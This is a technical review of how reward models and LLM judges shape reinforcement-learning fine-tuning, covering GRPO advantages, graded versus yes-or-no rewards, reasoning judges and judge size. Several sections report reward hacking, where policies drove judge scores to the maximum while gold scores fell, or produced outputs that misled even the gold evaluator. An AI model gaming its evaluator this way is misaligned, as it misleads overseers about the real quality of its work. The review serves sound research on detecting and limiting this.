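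In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group as Razin's paper, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each. They designed a version of accuracy that ignores ranking mistakes unlikely to affect training, such as favouring a worse answer that still scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so accuracy scores are still a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy.

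### Groups with no signal

The theorems describe the plain gradient, but GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.501 and 0.500 then produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. This largely removes the slowdown when the gaps are small but reliable. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO would probably have undone most of the thousandfold shrinking.

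GRPO cannot help when every reward in a group is the same. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy succeeds 1% of the time and each group has eight answers. The chance that a group contains no success is

$$0.99^8 \approx 0.923$$

About 92% of groups therefore produce no update from the reward. On average it takes 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to find one that does. Groups of 64 would lower the share with no update to 53%, but they use eight times as many attempts per prompt. As the policy improves, the share for groups of eight falls to 43% at a 10% success rate and under 1% at a 50% success rate. It then rises again, because a group in which all eight attempts succeed has no contrast either, and it is back to 92% at a 99% success rate.

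Several methods try to use less computation on such groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them. *CERO* (2026) predicts which prompts will produce a mixture of successes and failures to decide how to allocate attempts. In a check on 32,000 groups of eight, the predictions overestimated the average variance (0.154 against an actual 0.119) but closely tracked changes in it. These methods save computing power, but the policy still learns nothing from a prompt on which it always fails.

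A graded score could give the policy something to learn from even when every attempt in a group fails. If a judge gave eight failed attempts different marks between 0.1 and 0.4, those differences would produce an update. Whether the update helps depends on what the differences reflect.

### When the differences are noise

Suppose four answers are equally good, and a slightly noisy judge scores them 7.02, 7.00, 6.99 and 6.99. These scores give exactly the same advantages as the scores 8, 6, 5 and 5 in the first section's example, so the policy makes a full-sized update in response to noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that when one answer in a group scores higher than the rest, and the rest are tied, its advantage is the same however small the difference.

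One remedy is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by its standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noiseless. However, the division also preserves small, useful signals. *GDPO* (2026) tested removing it on a tool-calling task with separate rewards for correctness and format. Average accuracy barely changed (from 30.2% to 29.3%), but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76% to zero. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with small reward differences get small updates.

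### When partial credit holds training back

Even an accurate graded score can slow training down. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the policy starts by giving the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, its average reward is about −0.64. Both answers exceed that average by similar margins, 1.64 and 1.44. But training pushes the policy toward each answer in proportion to the answer's margin multiplied by its probability, so the push toward the mediocre answer is about 175 times as strong. Soon the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best answer, now even rarer, exceeds it by only about 0.2.

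If the mediocre answer also earns −1, the best answer is the only one with an above-average reward, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that partial credit for the mediocre answer can delay the policy for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. In this example, the policy reaches the best answer sooner without partial credit, even though the reward's variance is then only 0.004, compared with 0.52 with partial credit. This is consistent with the first theorem of Razin and colleagues, because they proved that low variance limits the speed of learning, not that high variance makes learning fast.

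Shang and colleagues saw the same problem when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to write responses that met two constraints, such as beginning with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. If the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the first reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the second let it learn both. If the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

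In some exceptions, the policy learned both constraints from half points but not from the all-or-nothing reward. When full success is extremely rare, an all-or-nothing reward leaves almost every group without a signal. For such cases, Shang and colleagues point to earlier work that began with partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward.

### Graded and yes-or-no rewards for free-form answers

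Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, compared the two kinds of reward on exam questions with reference answers written by experts. A 7-billion-parameter judge decided whether each answer matched the reference. The yes-or-no reward was its verdict, and the graded reward was roughly the probability it assigned to "correct". The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the table gives its accuracy after training with three algorithms:

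| Algorithm | Maths, yes-or-no | Maths, graded | Many subjects, yes-or-no | Many subjects, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.1% | 29.0% |

The graded reward helped two of the three algorithms on multi-subject questions and none in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge's confidence was so high in mathematics that the two rewards were nearly identical. With a 72-billion-parameter judge, the pattern was similar, except that the graded reward lowered the score by 1.5 points under REINFORCE++.

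The graded reward here measures the judge's confidence, so a reward of 0.6 means that the judge is unsure, not that the answer is 60% right. Su and colleagues also tried a cruder graded reward based on how many words the answer shared with the reference. On the multi-subject questions, it did 4 to 10 points worse than checking whether the answer contained the reference. A finer scale therefore helps only if it measures something relevant.

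### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As the policy improves, its answers cluster near the top of the scale, and the judge has to distinguish between fairly good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the judge's accuracy matters most on these high-scoring answers. The previous section's formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why. If the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers make up 63% of the optimal policy's output and the bottom half less than 1%, so mistakes about poor answers hardly matter.

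Judges can be least accurate when comparing answers from stronger models, where accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. Agreement was 66.2% for pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% for pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50%, the level expected from guessing, because they counted ties as errors. Ties also give GRPO no signal for preferring one answer over the other.

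To break the ties, they showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong answers and asked it to add criteria that distinguished the two answers in each pair. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one answer met. After GPT-4.1 refined the criteria using four varied pairs of strong answers, agreement on the harder pairs rose to 47.9%.

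The refined rubrics also trained better policies. The win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these contests, which may have inflated the gains, but the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Refinement with four less varied pairs of strong answers gave slightly higher agreement on the harder pairs (49.2%) but slightly worse policies, so accuracy among the best answers cannot fully explain the policy gains.

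## Do judges that write and reason train better policies than judges that only score?

A judge that writes out its reasoning can check an answer point by point before giving a verdict, which should help it separate an excellent answer from a good one. On fixed test sets, reasoning judges are usually more accurate. Experiments have given mixed results on whether they also train better policies. In one experiment, policies trained with reasoning judges earned much higher gold scores than those trained with judges that gave only a score. In another, judges that gave only a verdict did better in seven of eight comparisons. The results seem to depend a lot on how developers turn the judge's text into a number, and on whether the judge learned from examples of good reasoning or only from correct verdicts.

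### Turning a written verdict into a reward

GRPO needs a number for every answer, but a generative judge produces text. One common conversion uses the probability of the judge's verdict. The judge sees the policy's sampled answer $y$, labelled A, next to a reference answer $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the reward is the probability that it names A as the better one:

$$r(x,y) = P(\text{judge writes "A"} \mid x, y, y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

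A judge that answers immediately might give a clear winner a probability of 0.9 and a narrow winner 0.6. If the judge reasons first, it usually reaches a conclusion before giving its verdict, so the probability ends up close to 0 or 1. Three answers that all beat the reference might then get 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, even if they differ greatly in quality. Like the graded reward that Su and colleagues tested, this probability reflects the judge's confidence rather than the quality of the answer.

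A second way to convert a judge's output into a reward is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as Liu and colleagues do. A judge that puts 70% of its probability on a score of 7 and 30% on 8 gives a reward of 7.3.

A third conversion needs only the judge's verdicts, not its probabilities. The judge compares the sampled answers with one another, and each answer's reward is the number of others it beats. But comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgements, while scoring each answer separately takes eight.

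### Better rankings, similar policies

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that generative judges often give disappointing results in training because of how their verdicts are converted into rewards. They trained a scalar reward model and a generative one from the same Llama model on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative model ranked answers much more accurately on two benchmarks. But when its verdict probabilities were used as the reward, the resulting policy was only slightly better than the one trained with the scalar model.

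They propose that a reward should have two properties. Order preservation means that a better answer always gets a higher reward. Margin awareness means that the gap between two rewards is proportional to the gap in true quality. A reward with both properties is a rescaled and shifted version of true quality. Rescaling and shifting rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the policy receives the same advantages as it would if the rewards were the true quality.

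Counting wins within the group preserves order as long as the verdicts are right and contain no cycles. When there are cycles, Wang and colleagues look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judge's votes. It is doubtful that counting wins also gives margin awareness, as they claim. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 9, 5, 4.9 and 4.8. A perfect judge gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The true qualities would give +1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.63. Counting wins therefore reinforces the second answer, although it is below average and barely better than the last.

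Their other method comes closer. The judge compares each sampled answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers that the starting model wrote before training, and the reward is the number of anchors beaten. With eight anchors of mixed quality, the four answers might beat 8, 4, 4 and 4 of them, giving advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. This works only while the anchors cover the range of quality in the policy's answers. Once every answer beats all eight, the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

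The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering, trained with judges of the same size. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 are sets of open-ended prompts on which a model judge, here GPT-5, compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The MATH-500 problems have known answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
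| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 35.1% | 8.0% | 43.6% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

The headline gains, from 35.8% to 41.3% and from 8.0% to 11.2%, were achieved with eight judge votes per comparison, but most of the improvement remains with only one. The second gain is on ArenaHardV2, which has 500 prompts, so it amounts to 16 more wins. The improvement on MATH-500 is reassuring because that score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

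These results are good evidence that, with a reasoning judge, counting wins works better than using the verdict probability. They are weaker evidence that reasoning itself helps, because only the generative judge was trained on written human explanations. The main comparison also omits a scalar model whose scores were converted into wins, so part of the gain could come from the conversion alone.

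### Reasoning judges and high gold scores

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly. Their gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned about answers to a wide range of instructions and scored each from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. They used these examples to train two kinds of judge from Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to predict the score directly, while reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its score. The reasoning judges then went through a second training stage, using reinforcement learning, which mainly stopped them from producing malformed output.

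Liu and colleagues used the judges as reward models to train instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They tracked both the training judge's score and the gold score on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed this fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still fell, but later and less severely.

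The very high gold scores came from outputs that misled the judges, including the gold evaluator. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning judge can match the gold evaluator so closely, including its mistakes, that a policy trained against the judge also scores highly with the gold evaluator. The slow rise in scores before step 700 may reflect better answers, but no independent measure confirms it.

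### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold evaluator and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gold's reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
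| 8B, reasoning, imitated gold's reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |

The judges in the third and fourth rows also reasoned before scoring, but they were trained with reinforcement learning to produce the right score and never saw the gold evaluator's reasoning. Policies trained with them performed much like those trained with non-reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of reasoning judge differed by less than one point in agreement, yet the kind that had seen the gold evaluator's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores, while the other kind led to reward hacking.

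Rubrics did not make up for a judge's lack of reasoning. The gold evaluator wrote criteria for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used them both when learning to score and when training the policy. This judge agreed with the gold evaluator more than any other in the table, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to which judge will resist reward hacking in training.

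The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues had the gold evaluator reason at three levels of effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer, and their agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. The judge with the shortest reasoning led to the worst reward hacking. The middle one trained stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the longest reasoning.

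Imitating good reasoning may teach a judge to evaluate answers properly, which would make it harder to exploit. It may also teach the judge the gold evaluator's particular biases, so that both have the same weaknesses. Either could explain the high gold scores, and both could be true, but the second fits better with how the policies got their highest scores.

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to reason about every answer the policy samples. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run the reasoning judges as to train the policies, and a full run took about 120 hours. *Z-Reward*, a 2026 paper on image generation, avoids this by having a reasoning judge work out how likely each score is, then training a faster judge to predict those probabilities without reasoning.

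### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on short stories. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on Reddit votes, that picked the better of two stories without giving any reasoning. They used it to label about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the labelled pairs.

Answer-only judges learned to predict the label directly. Reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to imitate, so they learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct verdict. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained instead on reasoning written by the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched only 64.7% of the gold labels, compared with 83.2% for reinforcement learning.

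The judges then trained policies with online DPO (direct preference optimization), which works on pairs of answers. The policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the update minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred story, $y^-$ is the other, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other, measured from the starting model. The constant $\beta$ does the job of the KL penalty's weight. To reduce the effect of presentation order, the judge reads each pair both ways round, and the training program drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

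Reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating from the gold evaluator. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Leads in the seven settings ranged from 41 to 302 points. In the eighth, which used the smallest policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge led by 35 points.

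Five of the eight gaps had 95% intervals entirely above zero. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the comparisons between stories. Each setting had one training run per judge, so results could vary more between runs than these intervals reflect.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, against 60 for answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the reasoning judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.)

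A further experiment compared versions of the same reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. The judge's accuracy at classifying human-written stories rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version.

Raychev and colleagues suggest why a more accurate judge may not train a better policy. The accuracy test uses stories by people, but during training the judge reads stories by a policy that keeps changing. Even two judges with the same error rate can train different policies, because some pairs affect the policy much more than others. The reasoning judges were also rewarded only for their verdicts, so they may have learned reasoning that gives the right label for human stories but the wrong one for unfamiliar stories. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

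Reasoning does not seem harmful in itself. Before any training on the gold labels, the 4-billion-parameter judge led to a peak rating of 542 when it reasoned and 476 when it did not. After training, the peaks were 803 with reasoning and 961 without.

There are also reasons to doubt that training with answer-only judges produced better stories. The second judge mentioned earlier, which was almost evenly split overall, preferred the answer-only policy's stories in 25 of 40 cases when the training judges had 14 billion parameters, but in only 17 of 40 when they had 4 billion. In the 4-billion-parameter setting, almost all of the answer-only policy's stories also shared an opening line. The gold evaluator rated that policy well above the competing one, so it may have been rewarding a formula. With only 40 comparisons, though, the second judge's preference could easily be due to chance.

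### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can isolate the effect of reasoning:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, gives only a verdict |
| How reasoning judges learned | Imitated gold's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts |
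| What judges produced | Mainly a score for each answer | The better of two answers |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Tasks | General instructions | Short stories |
| Better judges by gold score | Reasoning | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings |

The most promising explanation for the disagreement is how the reasoning judges were trained, because Liu and colleagues tested it themselves. Their reasoning judges lost their advantage when they learned only from correct scores, without the gold evaluator's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges learned only from correct verdicts, also found no advantage. But training explains only part of the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues' judges then behaved much like non-reasoning judges, while Raychev and colleagues' judges usually did worse than non-reasoning ones.

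The gold evaluator's format could explain the rest. In both experiments, the judges that worked most like the gold evaluator trained the policies it rated highest. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also learn to miss the same flaws, and an answer-only Qwen3 judge may have the same biases as an answer-only Qwen3 evaluator. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. The nearly even split from their second judge is consistent with it, although that judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model. Rating the same stories with a reasoning evaluator from another family would test this directly.

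Comparing pairs instead of scoring single answers is an unlikely cause. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with 8-billion-parameter judges that picked the better of two answers, using each answer's win rate within its group as the reward. The reasoning judge again led to high gold scores and the non-reasoning one to reward hacking. (Training took about six times as long, so they tried only one policy.)

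Training length might matter, since the steep rise in the first experiment began only after step 700, and the second experiment had ended by then. However, a step involves different amounts of data in the two experiments, and nobody has run the story experiment for longer with all the ratings on one scale. The effect of the task is harder to assess. The reasoning judges were also more accurate than the score-only judges on stories, at least on those written by people, although one might expect reasoning to help less with stories than with factual questions.

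### Teaching judges with human critiques

If reasoning helps only when the judge has learned to reason well, developers need a source of good reasoning. They can use a stronger model or human critiques, but a judge that copies a stronger model may also copy its errors.

Whether a judge's verdicts are correct is a weak training signal on its own, because a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, meaning critiques that missed the main points people had made about the same answers. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare. The figures for judges may be too high,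 since a sound critique can make different points from a person's.

To improve the critiques, they gave the judge a bonus when its verdict was correct and its main arguments overlapped enough with those in a human critique. Few datasets contain human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for examples without them. They trained one policy with this judge and another with a judge that learned only from correct verdicts. Four outside models compared the policies' answers. On average, the first policy won 52.3% of comparisons and the second 39.4%, with the rest tied. All four models favoured the first policy, by margins of 5 to 23 percentage points. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

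Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, extract more detail from each human critique. A helper model lists the key points that a good critique of the two answers should cover, then marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. The judge's bonus depends on the counts $m$, $u$ and $e$ of these three marks:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers six points correctly, misses three and gets one wrong scores 12/17, or about 0.71. Leaving out the last point instead of getting it wrong would raise the score to 0.75. As in the earlier method, the bonus applies only to correct verdicts. The helper model, which the finished judge doesn't need, learned from 12,000 human critiques and then generated key points for another 48,000 examples that had only a preference label.

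Li, Wang and colleagues trained policies from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several judges. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy scored 42.8% with their judge and 40.5% with a judge trained only on correct verdicts. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, the scores were 87.1% and 83.7%, respectively. The policy had scored 84.8% on IFEval before training, so training with the verdict-only judge made it slightly worse at following instructions.

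In the same experiment, a judge trained with the simpler bonus for overlapping arguments produced a policy that scored 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 84.1% on IFEval, nearly the same as with the verdict-only judge. The large advantage that Wang and colleagues reported therefore did not carry over to different models and tests. Both experiments trained the policies for only 100 steps, too few to show whether these judges would resist reward hacking at around 1,000 steps, where Liu and colleagues saw the biggest changes.

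### Using the reward model's internal state

A scalar reward model can also provide more information than its score without writing anything. Before its last layer produces the score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, and answers that it treats as similar have similar lists. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses these lists to correct noisy scores. If two answers have similar lists but very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong.

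Their method replaces the original scores $r_i$ in a group with the values $x_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

where $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 for very similar answers and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term keeps each value near its original score, and the second pulls the values of similar answers together. The weight $\lambda$ here controls the smoothing and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. At $\lambda = 1$, two answers with identical internal representations and scores of 8 and 4 would move to about 6.7 and 5.3, if no other answer in the group resembled them.

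With GRPO and a Qwen2.5-7B policy, this raised the win rate on an earlier version of Arena-Hard from 51.5% to 57.8%, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.3% to 42.9%. For a Llama-3-8B policy, the AlpacaEval 2 figure rose less, from 34.9% to 37.6%. The Qwen policy's gain on Arena-Hard shrank from 6.3 points to 2.9 with a reward model whose internal similarities were less closely related to its scores.

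The researchers ran several controls to find the source of the gain. Measuring similarity by the scores alone gave about the same results as ordinary GRPO. Using the policy's internal state instead of the reward model's helped somewhat. Shuffling the reward model's lists among the answers made the policy worse than ordinary GRPO, which is good evidence that the similarities carry useful information.

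Another control moved every score in a group towards the group's average. It provides little evidence because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels that change almost exactly. Those runs should therefore have matched ordinary GRPO, so the spread in their AlpacaEval scores, from 34.5% to 36.4%, gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The 6.6-point gain for Qwen is much larger than that 1.9-point spread, but the 2.7-point gain for Llama is not much larger.

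## How capable must the judge be compared with the model it trains?

A judge can improve a policy much larger than itself, at least for a while. Larger judges usually let the policy improve more before its quality falls, and in some experiments enlarging the judge helped even when it was already larger than the policy. But researchers have rarely varied both sizes together, so there is little evidence for any required ratio. The information the judge has and the difficulty of judging the task can matter as much as the judge's size.

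### The rise and fall of the gold score

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the size of a reward model affects the point at which training starts to do harm. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against reward models of 3 million to 3 billion, without a KL penalty. One formula fitted the gold score for all of them:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

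Here $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further movement stops paying off. (The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

A single value of $\alpha$ worked for every reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward models grew. Setting the slope of the formula to zero shows what this means for the peak:

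$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and the gain disappears by a divergence of 55. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak moves to a divergence of 20 and the gain there rises to 1.79. Gao and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ mainly reflects the reward model's mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on.

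Gao and colleagues also trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. In this experiment, how far training could safely go depended on the judge's own ability and hardly at all on its ability relative to the policy. But two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they warn that the formula may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the judge.

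*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also reports that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

### When data is the limit

A larger judge is little use if it has too few examples to learn from. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models of Gao and colleagues did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true quality:

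$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer in the data suits a given prompt. The data term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and even the best of $2M$ random draws is only moderately better than the best of a few hundred.

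If every answer suited every prompt ($p = 1$), the gain could be at most $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data would raise the limit by 37%. With 600 comparisons, moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 7 would not raise the limit.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

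The ceiling does not depend on the judge's size, but size may still matter. The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all others. Under that assumption, a judge can learn nothing about an answer that is missing from the data. A real judge generalises from similar answers and from its pretraining, and a larger one probably generalises better.

### Larger judges for short stories

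The creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues included judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. The table lists the six best pairs of judge and policy, ranked by the average of their five highest gold ratings. These ratings come from comparisons pooled across all the main runs, so they are on a different scale from the ratings in the previous section.

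| Policy | Judge | Peak gold rating | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B, answer-only | 1,736 | 450 |
| 4B | 14B, answer-only | 1,719 | 430 |
| 4B | 8B, answer-only | 1,549 | 460 |
| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1,507 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B, answer-only | 1,488 | 420 |
| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1,451 | 440 |

The 4-billion-parameter policy did best when trained with the 14-billion answer-only judge. It rated 231 points higher than when trained with the 4-billion answer-only judge, which corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. Larger reasoning judges also tended to give better results, but less consistently, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one. The highest-rated policy overall was twice the size of its judge. If the aim is a good final policy rather than a large improvement from training, a larger policy can help as much as a larger judge.

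The 8-billion-parameter policy was less successful with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters. Its gold rating peaked near step 130, whereas the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the smaller ones near the end of the run. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. But it kept improving until step 450 with an answer-only judge that also had 4 billion parameters, so the size difference alone cannot explain the early peak. The early peak also does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who located their peaks by KL divergence rather than training step.

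Raychev and colleagues summarised the results with a formula in which every doubling of a model's size adds a fixed number of rating points:

| Judge type | Points per doubling of the policy | Points per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the average of each run's five best ratings, but such a close fit is less impressive with six coefficients and only 16 results. In effect, each type of judge has its own three-coefficient formula, fitted to eight runs. Each combination was run once, and the gold evaluator that produced the ratings also picked the five best.

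The formula also cannot show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge. In every run, either the policy or the judge had 4 billion parameters, so no run paired, for example, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The formula is built so that doubling the judge's size adds the same number of points for every policy. It supports the narrower conclusion that larger judges and larger policies were both associated with higher gold ratings over this range.

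### Do larger generators need larger judges?

The claim that they do comes from image generation. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, trained reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters at ByteDance. The reward was the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether a new image was better than a reference image. Human evaluators then scored how well the trained generators' images matched their prompts:

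| Generator | No judge | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream-3.0 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges helped both generators, but FLUX.1-dev got more than half of its total gain from the smallest judge, while Seedream-3.0 gained little until the judge had 4 billion parameters. The judges' accuracy on image pairs from public datasets rose with size, from 69% to 81%. Their accuracy on held-out pairs from their own training data did not rise consistently with size, and the judge with 4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 2 billion.

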